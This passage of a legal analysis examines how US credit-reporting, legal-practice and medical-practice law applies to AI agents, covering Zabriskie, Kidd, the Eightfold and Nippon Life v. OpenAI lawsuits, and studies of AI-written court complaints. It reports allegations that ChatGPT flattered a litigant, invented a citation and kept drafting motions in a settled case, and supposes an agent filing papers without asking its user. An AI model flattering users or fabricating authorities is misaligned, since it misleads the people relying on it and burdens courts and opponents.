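That reasoning is no longer the court's holding, because in October 2019 the judges replaced the opinion in *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* with an amended one. Judge J. Clifford Wallace, who wrote both versions for the majority, now assumed "without deciding" that Fannie Mae assembled or evaluated information, and ruled in its favour only because it lacked the required purpose. To count as a consumer reporting agency, a company must specifically intend to supply consumer reports. Fannie Mae intended to tell lenders which loans it would buy,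 and it didn't matter that some lenders also used the answer to decide whether to lend.

The amended opinion is less helpful to a company that sells AI agents for screening people. Fannie Mae was a possible buyer of the loan, whereas a company that scores job applicants for employers doesn't hire them itself. The majority also stressed that the program's output contained nothing about the borrower's creditworthiness that the lender or a credit bureau hadn't already supplied. An AI agent that searches the web or draws conclusions about someone's character does add information. The court's last reason was that Congress had designed Fannie Mae to deal with lenders, not borrowers, and few other companies can use that argument.

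Judge Robert Lasnik, who dissented, did address who was assembling the information. Desktop Underwriter ran on Fannie Mae's own network, and lenders reached it through a website or a connected system. Credit bureaus paid Fannie Mae $1 for each report they sent through Desktop Underwriter. The contract described Fannie Mae as the lender's "agent" in obtaining credit data. Lasnik compared Fannie Mae to a company that owns a laser measuring device, points it wherever a customer asks and sells the customer the measurement.

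FTC staff have written that a company doesn't become a consumer reporting agency by selling software that its customers use to process credit reports. Lasnik thought this guidance didn't apply because the staff had assumed that the seller had no further connection to the information. Many AI agents also run on their provider's computers, so his reasoning would cover them. But he was dissenting, and the Ninth Circuit has left the question open.

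A software company might also argue that it is the customer's legal agent, so the customer is not a third party. In 2004 a federal court in Pennsylvania accepted a version of this argument for Freddie Mac, another large buyer of mortgages, and treated it and the lender as joint users of the same credit reports. In 2009 a federal court in Connecticut rejected the idea of joint users as contrary to the Act's purpose. The argument is also risky for companies that sell hiring software. In the discrimination case *Mobley v. Workday*, a court let claims against such a company proceed because it was plausible that the company was the employers' agent, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*.

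### Thomson Reuters and the purpose of a search

In 2014 Lindsey Kidd was the leading candidate for a job with Georgia's public health department. The department looked Kidd up on CLEAR, an online platform where Thomson Reuters sells summaries of court, property and other records. CLEAR wrongly listed a conviction for theft, and Kidd couldn't correct the mistake in time to get the job.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, held in *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters Corporation* (2019) that Thomson Reuters was not a consumer reporting agency. Kidd had argued that it was enough for a company to intend to supply a report that turned out to meet the definition of a consumer report. Judge Christopher Droney disagreed and held that the company must specifically intend to supply consumer reports. The department had used the report to make a hiring decision,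 but Thomson Reuters had tried to prevent such use.

Thomson Reuters had a lot of evidence of this. It marketed CLEAR for law enforcement, fraud prevention and identity checks. It asked subscribers how they planned to use the platform, banned employment checks in its contracts and made users confirm a permitted purpose before every search. It also investigated complaints and closed some accounts. Between 2012 and 2016, customers ran 144 million searches, and the company received misuse reports about 46 of them, roughly one in three million.

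Droney warned that a disclaimer alone would not have been enough. If a company knows that many customers use its information as consumer reports and doesn't take adequate steps to stop them, a jury can infer that it intends that use. The FTC had already enforced the Act against a company that sold background checks while denying that it was a reporting agency.

This matters for general AI agents because employers can use them for background checks whether or not the provider intended it. A provider that does no more than forbid employment screening in its terms has only the weakest part of Thomson Reuters' defence. It may also know more than Thomson Reuters did. The 46 cases were only the reported ones, whereas an AI company that analyses its users' conversations might find thousands of requests to vet job applicants. A court would then have to decide how many such requests are too many,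 and *Kidd* sets no number.

Both courts considered a company's intentions. In *Zabriskie*, the Ninth Circuit distinguished a "person" who can form an intention from an inanimate process that merely has a result. Suppose an employer asks an AI agent to shortlist applicants, and the agent looks up their social media accounts without being told to. Unless courts start to treat software as a person, those searches don't by themselves show that the agent's provider intended to supply consumer reports. A plaintiff would need evidence about the company, such as how it designed and advertised the agent or what it did once it knew about the searches.

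### The lawsuit against Eightfold

Erin Kistler, who has about 19 years of experience in product and project management, applied for several jobs at PayPal in December 2025 through web addresses containing "eightfold.ai/careers". She didn't get an interview. Eightfold AI sells hiring software to more than 100 companies, including PayPal and Microsoft. On 20 January 2026, Kistler and another applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in a California state court on behalf of everyone in a similar position. Eightfold moved the case to federal court on 2 March, according to AI CERTs, and Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) gives the federal case number as 3:26-cv-1768.

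The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold builds profiles from much more than the application form, including social media profiles, location data, internet and device activity, and cookies. They say Eightfold confirms in its privacy policy that it takes professional data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, and claims in its marketing to have profiles of more than a billion people. They also allege that Eightfold keeps applicants' data and can reuse it to assess other people for other jobs.

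The main product is a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. The plaintiffs, citing a post by an Eightfold engineer, describe three stages. First, a language model compares the applicant's experience with the job description, even when the job titles differ. The software then calculates features such as the overlap in skills, the fit in seniority and the resemblance to people who have done the job well. Finally, a model trained on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes combines these features to predict success. The plaintiffs say employers typically look only at applicants with high scores.

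The plaintiffs' argument closely follows the definitions. They argue that Eightfold is an agency because employers pay it to regularly assemble and evaluate information on applicants, and it supplies the results for hiring decisions. On their theory, the score and profile are consumer reports, so Eightfold should have obtained certain promises from employers before supplying the reports, and applicants should have had a chance to see and correct the information before an employer rejected them. The plaintiffs make a parallel claim under a 1975 California statute.

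Eightfold denies the central factual claim. It told the press that it does "not scrape social media and the like", according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*. The National Law Review reports that the company also said it works with data that candidates share or customers provide. In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), that the FCRA doesn't cover software that analyses information from applicants for an employer's internal use. MLex also reported a July brief in which the company called the Act a lasting solution to a different problem.

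The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the motion. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still treated the question as open on 1 October. Eightfold needs to win on the law to get the case dismissed, because a judge at this stage generally has to assume that plausible factual allegations are true. Its denial that it scrapes social media is unlikely to be enough.

*Kidd* is little help to Eightfold, because Eightfold's product is meant for hiring. Eightfold's position also differs from Fannie Mae's, because it has no transaction of its own with the applicant. The National Law Review raises the exclusion for first-hand information as another possible defence, but a CV mostly describes someone's dealings with past employers, not with Eightfold. Eightfold's best argument is that each employer assembles and evaluates its own applicants' information, using Eightfold's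 software as a tool. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the California court hearing the case, accepted that argument in January 2019 but dropped it that October.

TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) defends this view. It proposes that courts ask who gathered and analysed the applicant's information, and who delivered a report to someone else. It points out that a company selling database software doesn't become a reporting agency because customers store personal data in it. These questions are sensible, but the answers don't clearly favour Eightfold. A Match Score is a new judgement about the applicant, from a model that Eightfold trained on other people's careers, whereas a database returns what the customer put in. Eightfold can reply that the employer decides what the job requires, and its own documents describe the score as a measure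 of fit with one position, not a general rating of the person.

If the plaintiffs win, many companies besides Eightfold could be affected. Holland & Hart's *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect* suggests that the Act could cover any outside AI tool that assembles data on applicants and evaluates them for employers.

### Federal guidance and its withdrawal

The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes most of the rules under the FCRA, once supported the plaintiffs' theory. In a 2024 circular on background dossiers and algorithmic scores for workers, the CFPB wrote, as the plaintiffs quote it, that a company "could" be assembling or evaluating information if it collects data on consumers to train an algorithm that scores workers. The same applied if the company produced scores with data from anywhere other than the employer receiving them, such as public sources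 or its other customers. On this view, a company could come under the Act because it had trained its model on data about other people, even if it never searched the web for a particular applicant.

The CFPB rescinded the circular in 2025, as the technology site Built In reports. The circular was an interpretation of the Act, so rescinding it didn't change the Act itself. Courts can still adopt the circular's reasoning if they find it persuasive, but employers and software companies can no longer treat it as the regulator's position.

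The main official guidance left on these definitions is probably *40 Years of Experience with the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, a 2011 FTC staff report. Both appeals courts found parts of it persuasive in 2019, though it doesn't bind them. The report also gives the staff's view, based on a 1997 letter, that a seller of software isn't an agency. The remaining guidance is therefore more favorable to software companies than the circular was, but the staff had in mind a program that a customer buys and runs alone. The report offers little guidance on an agent that runs on its provider's computers and chooses its own sources.

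### An employer's agent, a vendor's agent and a consumer's agent

Three examples show how much depends on who runs the agent and who receives the result. In the first, a bakery owner uses a general AI agent to search the web for information about an applicant for shop manager. In the second, a vendor sells an agent that does such searches for 200 employers. In the third, a woman who wants a mortgage has her own AI agent collect her bank statements, payslips and rent receipts and send them to a lender.

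| Element | Bakery's agent | Vendor's agent | Borrower's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who might be the agency | The bakery or the agent's provider | The vendor | The agent's provider |
| Fee | Provider only | Yes | Yes, if she pays for the agent |
| Regular practice | Bakery no, provider possibly | Yes | Possibly |
| Assembles or evaluates | Bakery yes, provider uncertain | Very probably | Probably |
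| Intends to supply consumer reports | Bakery no, provider probably not | Yes | Disputed |
| Third party receives the report | Not from the bakery | Yes, the employers | Yes, the lender |
| Likely result | Neither is an agency | Agency | Unsettled |

The bakery is the easiest case. It gathers the information for its own use, so it doesn't supply a report to anyone. The agent's provider does send information to someone else, the bakery, and on Lasnik's reasoning it may also have assembled that information. But the provider sells a general product, and under *Kidd* it probably lacks the necessary intent unless it advertises the agent as a hiring tool or ignores its widespread use as one. If the agent buys a report from a background-check company, that company is probably an agency, and the bakery has to follow the Act's rules for employers that use consumer reports.

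The bakery's position would change if it started sharing its findings. Suppose 50 landlords, each with an AI agent that looks into prospective tenants, form a nonprofit association to pool the results. When a tenant applies to one landlord, the association sends that landlord what the others' agents found. The association regularly assembles information and supplies it to third parties for housing decisions. It may well be an agency even if it charges nothing, because the Act covers cooperative nonprofit arrangements. The exclusion for first-hand experience wouldn't cover what the agents found online.

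The vendor meets every element on a natural reading. Its agent decides which sites to search and which pages concern the right person, then writes an assessment for a paying employer. The vendor could argue that the employer does this work itself by running the agent, but that argument is weak when the employer doesn't know where the agent will look.

It is harder to say whether the Act covers a vendor whose agent reads only the CVs that applicants sent to a particular employer, ranks them by that employer's criteria and never combines data from different customers. This is roughly how Eightfold describes its business. The vendor gathers nothing from outside, so the comparison with ordinary software is strongest here. But "evaluating" is enough under the Act, and a ranking is an evaluation. The answer depends on whether the vendor or the employer does the evaluating, which the Ninth Circuit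 declined to decide.

The borrower's agent fits much of the definition's wording because it assembles information that bears on her creditworthiness and sends it to a lender that will use it to decide on a loan. The provider can argue that its purpose is to carry out her instructions, much as an email service does when she attaches the same files. *Sweet v. LinkedIn* (2015) gives this argument some support. LinkedIn sold employers a way to find people who might have worked with an applicant. A federal magistrate judge in California held that the results were not consumer reports, as Mintz's *California District Court Holds That LinkedIn's "Reference Searches" Function* (2015) explains. One reason was that LinkedIn had gathered the employment histories to help its users share them. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

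The Act has no general exemption for reports that consumers request, which weakens the provider's case. It permits an agency to supply a report when the consumer instructs it to in writing, so Congress evidently expected some requested reports to count as consumer reports. The provider also has a weaker case if it advertises the agent for loan applications or if lenders pay it.

What the agent does with the records probably matters too. If it forwards the bank's own statements unchanged, it is close to a courier. If it adds up her income, leaves out what it considers irrelevant and writes the lender a summary, it is evaluating her finances. It can then make the kind of mistake Desktop Underwriter made when it treated the Zabriskies' short sale as a foreclosure.

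## Giving legal advice and drafting court papers

Federal statutes define investment advisers and consumer reporting agencies, but each state defines the practice of law for itself, usually through its highest court. The same answer from a chatbot can be lawful in one state and unauthorised practice in another. For example, Texas exempts a good deal of legal software, and Arizona licenses paraprofessionals, who don't need a law degree, to handle some court cases.

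### What counts as practising law

In 2002 a task force of the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national body for lawyers, drafted a model definition of the practice of law. Under the draft, anyone who advised other people on their legal rights, chose or drafted legal documents for them, or represented them in court would be presumed to be practising law. Federal competition officials objected that this would shut out useful rivals to lawyers. In 2003 the ABA left the definition to the states, suggesting only that they start from the idea of applying legal principles and judgement to another person's circumstances.

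Most states use some mix of these tests. In its complaint against OpenAI, the insurer Nippon Life (2026) relies on a definition that the Illinois Supreme Court adopted in 1933. The definition covers preparing court papers, managing a case for a client, drawing up "legal instruments of all kinds" and, in general, all legal advice to clients.

The tests overlap, but a person can meet one without the others. Someone who tells a friend that her employer owes her overtime has applied the law to the friend's situation without writing anything. Someone who drafts a will from a customer's answers has prepared a legal document, but may not have given any advice. Representation is usually the easiest to recognise, because the representative signs papers or speaks to the judge on someone else's behalf.

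Helping someone with a simple form can count as practising law. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* describes an earlier opinion that anyone may fill in and file the forms filed with the state to set up their own company, but that a person without a licence who advises them on how to do it is practising law.

### Why people who represent themselves are exempt

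People may represent themselves in court without a licence, known as appearing pro se. In the federal courts, this right dates from the Judiciary Act of 1789, which President Washington signed the day before Congress proposed the Bill of Rights (Shah and Levy, 2026, *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*).

People who represent themselves are exempt from licensing because its purpose is to protect clients, and they have none. Their mistakes mainly harm themselves, whereas a helper's mistakes harm the person they are helping.

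In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a legal brief because an unlicensed agent had signed it for the plaintiff. According to Kalish's *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026), the court saw the licensing rule as protecting the litigant from the "ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

Payment matters less in law than in the other fields. In Iowa, someone who sells a neighbour's house as a favour needs no licence, but in many states an unpaid friend who drafts a neighbour's lawsuit is practising law. Although prosecutors rarely pursue people who help their friends this way, an AI company can't escape these laws just by making its chatbot free.

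The exemption also leaves a gap. If a woman signs and files a motion that her cousin wrote, the court will normally treat her as representing herself and accept it, even though her cousin may have broken the law by writing it.

### From blank forms to software that asks questions

Long before chatbots, courts had to decide whether selling a legal form was practising law. Most eventually allowed printed forms and general instructions, because the publisher tells every buyer the same thing and the buyer decides what to write. The Illinois State Bar Association describes a trend towards letting people complete pre-printed forms as long as nobody gives them legal advice. In *Florida Bar v. Brumbaugh* (1978), the Florida Supreme Court let a secretary sell divorce forms and type in what her customers had written down, but she could not tell them which forms they needed or how to fill them in.

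Software made this line harder to apply, since a program can ask the questions and choose the wording. In *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology* (1999), a committee appointed by the Texas Supreme Court sued the publisher of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program with more than 100 legal forms. Users answered questions about themselves, and the program suggested suitable documents and adapted the text to their answers. A federal judge held that this went beyond publishing forms and banned sales of the program in Texas, despite its disclaimer.

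The ban lasted only a few months. The Texas legislature changed the statute so that the practice of law does not include making or selling legal software, as long as the product clearly and conspicuously states that it is not a substitute for a lawyer's advice. A federal appeals court then set the ban aside. The judge's reasoning about tailored documents no longer governs such products in Texas, but a court in a state without a similar statute could still adopt it.

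*In re Reynoso*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2007, involved a program that made more of the user's legal choices for him. Jayson Reynoso paid $219 to use a website that prepared bankruptcy papers. The program determined where each of his answers belonged on the official forms, selected which of his property to claim as exempt from his creditors, and added the legal citations. Its owner advertised it as an "expert system" that knew the law.

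The owner argued that it had only licensed software, which Reynoso used to prepare his own papers. The court held that the owner had practised law in California without a licence by offering "personalized — albeit automated — counsel". The court limited its ruling to the facts, which included the boastful advertising. A company that makes the same program but describes it modestly could try to distinguish the case on that ground.

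LegalZoom, an online document company, had customers answer a questionnaire. Its software used the answers to complete a template for a will or a company's founding papers, and an employee checked the spelling and consistency. In *Janson v. LegalZoom* (2011), Missouri customers sued to get their money back. Judge Nanette Laughrey saw no problem with selling blank forms, but refused to throw out the claims about the finished documents. She saw little difference between what LegalZoom did and what a lawyer does when he asks a client questions and then writes the document. People had programmed the software to apply Missouri law. The case settled before trial.

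A remark in *Lola v. Skadden* (2015) seems to support the opposite view. David Lola, a lawyer, earned $25 an hour sorting documents for a large law firm under strict instructions. He claimed overtime pay, which federal law denies to people who are practising law. The Second Circuit let the claim proceed, noting that both sides had agreed that a person doing tasks "that could otherwise be performed entirely by a machine" is not practising law.

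The court was repeating a concession in an unpublished order, and everyone in 2015 had keyword-search software in mind. Read literally, the remark would mean that work stops being legal work as soon as software can do it, which would now leave little legal work. But the dispute was over whether Lola had used any legal judgement. In the three cases about software, the programs made choices that normally call for legal judgement, and each court attributed those choices to the company behind the program.

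A chatbot is far from a blank form on this scale. It has no fixed template, asks about whatever seems relevant, and can write a document that no lawyer at the company has ever seen. LegalZoom's software, by contrast, could choose only among clauses that people had prepared in advance.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026, in the first major test of these rules against a chatbot. An earlier federal case against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", was about its advertising. The account that follows is Nippon Life's, and no court has made findings on OpenAI's part in the events.

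Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance with Nippon Life through her employer. Nippon Life stopped paying her benefits in November 2021, and she sued. The two sides settled on 2 January 2024. She gave up all claims connected with her policy in return for a payment, and the court dismissed the case with prejudice, so she could not bring it again.

A year later she asked her lawyer to challenge the settlement, and he replied that the case could not be reopened. She uploaded his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and, on 22 January 2025, filed a ChatGPT-drafted motion to reopen the case. In it she argued, among other things, that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page.

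The judge denied the motion three weeks later and wrote that "second thoughts" were not a valid reason to reopen a lawsuit. By then Dela Torre had started a second case against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon Life to it. In the first case, Nippon Life counts 21 further motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements. In the second, it counts 44 motions and similar papers and 14 requests for judicial notice. One document appears in both of the second case's lists, so the total after her first motion is 87.

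Nippon Life's evidence that ChatGPT wrote these papers is mostly circumstantial. The papers share ChatGPT's tone and layout, including a small scales-of-justice icon beside the headings. One cites a 2013 federal decision called *Carr v. Gateway* that, according to Nippon Life, does not exist. When Nippon Life asked ChatGPT about the case, the chatbot produced a summary and the same false citation. In court papers, Dela Torre has described ChatGPT as a tool for people without lawyers.

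Nippon Life claims that OpenAI wrongly induced Dela Torre to break the settlement (tortious interference with a contract), helped her use court procedures for an improper purpose, in this case revenge (aiding abuse of process), and practised law without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its legal costs and other losses, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

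These claims can succeed or fail separately. The National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) notes that the abuse-of-process claim depends on Dela Torre's motives and on what OpenAI knew, not on whether a chatbot can practise law. The third claim affects many more people, because a broad order on it could stop ChatGPT from giving tailored legal help to anyone in Illinois, including people with good cases.

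#### Two Illinois statutes

Illinois has two laws that might apply, and Nippon Life sued under the older one, the nineteenth-century Attorney Act, which forbids any "person" to practise law without a licence. The *Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act* (1917) makes it a misdemeanour for a corporation to practise law. Kalish considers the 1917 Act the obvious fit, and explains that it was passed when lawyers faced competition from companies that did legal work.

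The choice of statute matters because of OpenAI's defence. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes the company's argument that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill. That argument has some force under a law about persons who practise, particularly since Nippon Life sometimes alleges in its complaint that ChatGPT itself practised law. It would be much weaker under section 1 of the 1917 Act (Illinois General Assembly, *705 ILCS 220/1*), which forbids a corporation "to render or furnish legal services or advice", because a company can furnish advice whether or not a person generates it.

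Nippon Life may have had practical reasons for its choice. The Attorney Act's remedies include actual damages and a civil penalty of up to $5,000, which goes to a legal aid foundation, according to the Illinois General Assembly. The 1917 Act is mainly a criminal law. It also exempts corporations "organized not for pecuniary profit" (Illinois General Assembly, *705 ILCS 220/5*), and one of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation, is a nonprofit.

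If OpenAI wins on the meaning of the word "person", the ruling might decide very little, because another plaintiff or a prosecutor could still bring a case under the 1917 Act.

#### OpenAI's motion and Nippon Life's reply

On 15 May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It calls ChatGPT a research aid and a tool, and says that users agree not to treat its answers as a substitute for professional advice. It argues that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, and that the quality of her arguments was a matter for her and the judges in her cases.

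Nippon Life replied that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that product liability law holds companies responsible for the tools they make. It also claims that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. The two sides also disagree about whether software can intend anything, which matters most for the claim about the broken settlement.

The older software cases favour Nippon Life on the licensing claim. The owner of the bankruptcy website in *Reynoso* also argued that it had supplied a tool to a man representing himself, and lost. ChatGPT allegedly assessed one woman's correspondence and wrote motions for her case, which is at least as personal as the help the website gave. OpenAI can answer that *Reynoso* concerned a product sold specifically for legal work by a company that boasted of its expertise, whereas ChatGPT is a general assistant. California law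 also governed that case, so it doesn't bind a court applying Illinois law.

OpenAI may have a better argument, which it has not made prominently, that the Attorney Act gives a client's opponent no claim of this kind. If the licensing rule protects any client here, it is Dela Torre, and she is not suing. Nippon Life is her opponent, and it complains more that ChatGPT let her keep litigating than that it served her badly. A court could accept this argument without deciding whether ChatGPT practises law.

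Eran Kahana, a lawyer, would judge OpenAI by how it designed ChatGPT. In Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, he argues that the line between legal information and legal practice depends on what a system is built to do and to refuse, and that disclaimers don't matter. According to Nippon Life, OpenAI banned tailored legal advice in its usage policies on 29 October 2025, but a rule for users doesn't stop the chatbot from answering. Kahana's approach would give companies a definite standard to design for, but it would also require ChatGPT to turn away people whose only other option is to guess.

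The court had not ruled on OpenAI's motion by 9 October 2026.

### AI-written complaints in federal court

Dela Torre's case is extreme, but many more people now sue without a lawyer. Shah and Levy report that, excluding prisoners' cases, people without lawyers filed about 11% of federal civil cases for two decades and 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Kalish cites two studies as finding AI-flagged writing in over 18% of filings by people without lawyers, though neither study found quite that.

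The 18% figure comes from Shah and Levy, who randomly sampled 200 complaints (the documents that start lawsuits) from each year from 2019 to 2026. They ran all 1,600 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, which flagged 1.0% of complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. The sample includes complaints by both lawyers and people representing themselves, but its source contains too few by people representing themselves. If they use AI more than lawyers do, the true share of their complaints written with AI is higher than 18%.

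The detector's error rate appears low. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, almost all of which must have been written by people, and an earlier evaluation found that it misses between 0.5% and 3.8% of AI-written text. The small sample is a bigger source of doubt, because with only 200 complaints from 2026, the real figure could easily be between 13% and 24%.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examines 12,842 complaints from 2018 to 2025, all filed by people without lawyers, in civil rights cases and a mixed category of claims under other statutes. It scores each complaint on how uniform its sentences are, how varied its vocabulary is and how often it uses words that AI models favour, rather than using a commercial detector. Some people write this way without AI, so the study subtracts the share of complaints that scored as high before ChatGPT came out. The estimated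 share written with AI is then 13.9% among complaints written from scratch, and 9.8% when complaints on standard court forms are included.

The method measures trends better than it identifies individual documents, and it probably misses people who used AI only for research or who rewrote an AI draft. Both studies still find a steep rise from almost nothing in about three years.

It is less certain that AI caused the growth in lawsuits. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises Shah and Levy for relying on a proprietary detector and ignoring other explanations. For example, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division froze new cases and lost 70% of its lawyers, which may have left more people to sue on their own. That could account for some of the recent civil rights cases, but it doesn't explain why, in Cohen-Sasson's data, the trend was almost flat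 until late 2022 and then rose by about three percentage points a year. Both studies also find little or no growth in specialised fields such as patent law, where chatbots are presumably less helpful.

### Who benefits and who pays

The first argument for allowing this help is that some people would otherwise have none. Utah's trial scheme is meant to serve them. Cohen-Sasson found that average quarterly filings by people without lawyers rose by 55% after ChatGPT's release, while filings through lawyers fell by only 3%. This suggests that most of the new filers had not switched from using lawyers.

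Some of them benefit. Shah and Levy find that the number of cases that people without lawyers settled within 180 days of filing rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. They can't show that the settlements were good, but opponents might otherwise have ignored the several hundred additional people who settled each quarter. Upsolve, a New York nonprofit, has claimed that trained volunteers have a free-speech right to advise people sued over debts.

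The complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged contained 37% more legal citations per thousand words than the others, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. The flagged group did not win more often. The study suggests that AI has widened "access to drafting" more than access to a remedy. One possible reason is that chatbots tend to agree with their users, and so encourage people with weak claims to sue. Nippon Life says this happened to Dela Torre.

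Shah and Levy, by contrast, find that outcomes for people without lawyers have hardly changed since before ChatGPT. The two results are compatible because Shah and Levy compare all such cases over time, while Cohen-Sasson compares flagged and unflagged complaints from the same period, and flagged complaints are still a minority. People who use AI may also have had weaker cases to begin with.

The share of self-represented plaintiffs who asked the court to waive its fee because they couldn't afford it fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, so newcomers to the courts are not mainly the poorest people, either.

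The burden falls largely on judges and opposing parties. In the second quarter of 2025, an average case brought without a lawyer produced 23.3 docket entries, such as motions and orders, in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. Because there were also more cases, the total per court rose by 158%. Judges have to deal with all of this, and only Congress can add more judges. Opponents have to respond, usually through lawyers who charge by the hour. Nippon Life puts its costs at about $300,000 for a dispute it had already paid to settle.

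Courts can already fine litigants who abuse the system or require them to get permission before filing anything more. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) describes a Missouri court that ordered a man to pay $10,000 over an appeal that cited invented cases, and a Michigan litigant who was fined $2,900. In January 2026 a federal appeals court reminded people without lawyers that "Accuracy and honesty matter," but declined to punish a man suspected of citing invented cases.

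Such penalties fall only on the user, who may have believed the chatbot and may be unable to pay. A ban on unlicensed practice applies to the company, which can change the product for everyone. But it prohibits helping a tenant with a sound defence to an eviction as well as drafting someone's 87th frivolous motion. If the problem is the burden on courts and opponents, it makes more sense to hold companies responsible for false citations, or for continuing to draft motions in a case that a judge has closed, than to forbid legal help altogether. Some courts are also trying to offer safer help themselves. Alaska's, for example, are working with a technology company on a chatbot for people without lawyers.

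### An eviction case in four steps

Suppose a landlord in Chicago sues to evict a tenant who owes $2,400 in rent. The tenant withheld it because his heating didn't work for six weeks in winter. He can't afford a lawyer, so he gives the court papers to a general AI agent that he pays for by subscription.

The agent first explains that a tenant who misses the deadline to respond can lose the case automatically. This is legal information, which anyone may give. The agent then reads a tenant's summons and tells him that he has until 14 March. Although this answer concerns his own case, repeating a printed date takes no more legal judgement than a clerk would use. If the date depends on whether the landlord delivered the papers properly, the agent has to apply the law to work it out, and the answer starts to look like advice.

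Next, the tenant describes the broken heating. The agent tells him to argue that the landlord failed to keep the flat fit to live in, and to leave out his complaint about noisy neighbours. Under the Illinois definition, a human stranger who gave this advice would be practising law. The reasoning in *Reynoso* implies that the company that provides the agent would be too. In Texas, the company could rely on the software exemption if it displayed the required disclaimer, although the legislature wrote that exemption in 1999 with products like Quicken Family Lawyer in mind.

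The agent then drafts the tenant's answer, the document in which a defendant responds to a lawsuit. If the tenant has chosen the defence himself and the agent only copies his words onto the court's standard form, the agent does roughly what the Florida secretary was allowed to do. If the agent chooses the defence, arranges the facts to support it and cites the law, it has prepared a court paper for someone else, which Illinois treats as practising law even if the agent gives no separate advice. The tenant may still sign and file the answer as his own, since he is representing himself.

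Finally, the agent files the answer. If he has read and signed it and the agent only uploads it to the court's website, the agent acts as a courier. The position is much worse if he has told the agent to "deal with the case" and it signs his name, files the answer and later responds to the landlord's motions without asking him, because he is then representing himself in name only.

The tenant could suffer for this even if the agent's arguments are sound. Illinois courts can treat papers that an unlicensed person files for someone else as having no legal effect. Since *Downtown Disposal Services v. City of Chicago* (2012), they decide this case by case, considering circumstances such as whether the mistake was innocent. But if the judge strikes out the answer after 14 March, the tenant will have missed his deadline and may lose his home.

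## Diagnosing, treating and prescribing

Each state also defines the practice of medicine in its own medical practice act. Makers of medical software may face federal regulation too, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and a program can be one. No federal agency similarly regulates software that drafts lawsuits.

### What the practice acts cover

New York's act defines medicine as "diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing for any human disease, pain, injury", deformity or physical condition. California makes it a crime for an unlicensed person to diagnose, treat or prescribe for any "ailment, blemish, deformity, disease, disfigurement, disorder, injury" or other physical or mental condition, which literally covers advice about a spot on someone's chin. Pennsylvania's definition, which the law firm Cooley quotes, is vaguer still, describing medicine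 as an art and science that aims at "the cure of diseases and the preservation of the health of man". It makes an exception for spiritual healing and prayer, but it is otherwise so broad that it could include fitness training.

As with legal practice in many states, none of the three definitions requires payment. Taken literally, they would cover a father who gives his daughter honey for a cough. California exempts "the domestic administration of family remedies", and prosecutors elsewhere have higher priorities. Because the definitions are so broad, the limits of medical practice depend heavily on custom and on which cases regulators choose to bring.

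### From health information to diagnosis

By custom, anyone may give out health information. The reasoning is much the same as for Lowe's newsletter and blank legal forms, since a medical encyclopedia is written for everyone and its author has no patient. A practical reason not to regulate such information is that people who know the signs of a stroke call an ambulance sooner.

A chatbot can move from general information to diagnosis and treatment within a few messages. Suppose a woman writes that urinating has burned for two days. If the chatbot explains that bladder infections often cause this, it has given her information she could find in an encyclopedia. If it then asks about fever, back pain and pregnancy, and concludes that she probably has a bladder infection, it has taken a history and made a diagnosis, much as a doctor would by telephone. If it also names an antibiotic and a dose,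 it has moved into treatment.

Cooley advises companies to draw the line roughly here, between generic tips on managing stress and a chatbot that asks about symptoms, offers a diagnosis or recommends treatment. This is a law firm's advice, though, and courts have yet to test it on a chatbot that claims no licence. Mental health is the hardest area because conversation is itself a way of providing care there, as the Petrie-Flom Center essay observes, and a few sympathetic questions can be support, assessment and therapy at once.

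Prescribing is much easier to recognise. Federal law lets a pharmacist dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer it. The woman's chatbot can recommend an antibiotic, but a pharmacist can't dispense one on that recommendation.

### When software is a medical device

The federal definition of a device includes products "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease" or in its cure, treatment or prevention. Because the definition depends on intended use, it can cover software that never touches a patient.

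The FDA doesn't have to accept a company's account of what its product is for. Under the agency's rules, evidence of intended use includes the product's design, advertising and distribution, and what the company's representatives say about it. In a 1992 case about surgeons' gloves, a federal court wrote that a manufacturer can't escape the definition of a device merely by saying it did not intend to sell one. For much the same reason, Thomson Reuters needed more than a disclaimer to stay outside the FCRA. Cooley adds that a disclaimer can hurt a company by showing that it knew the law.

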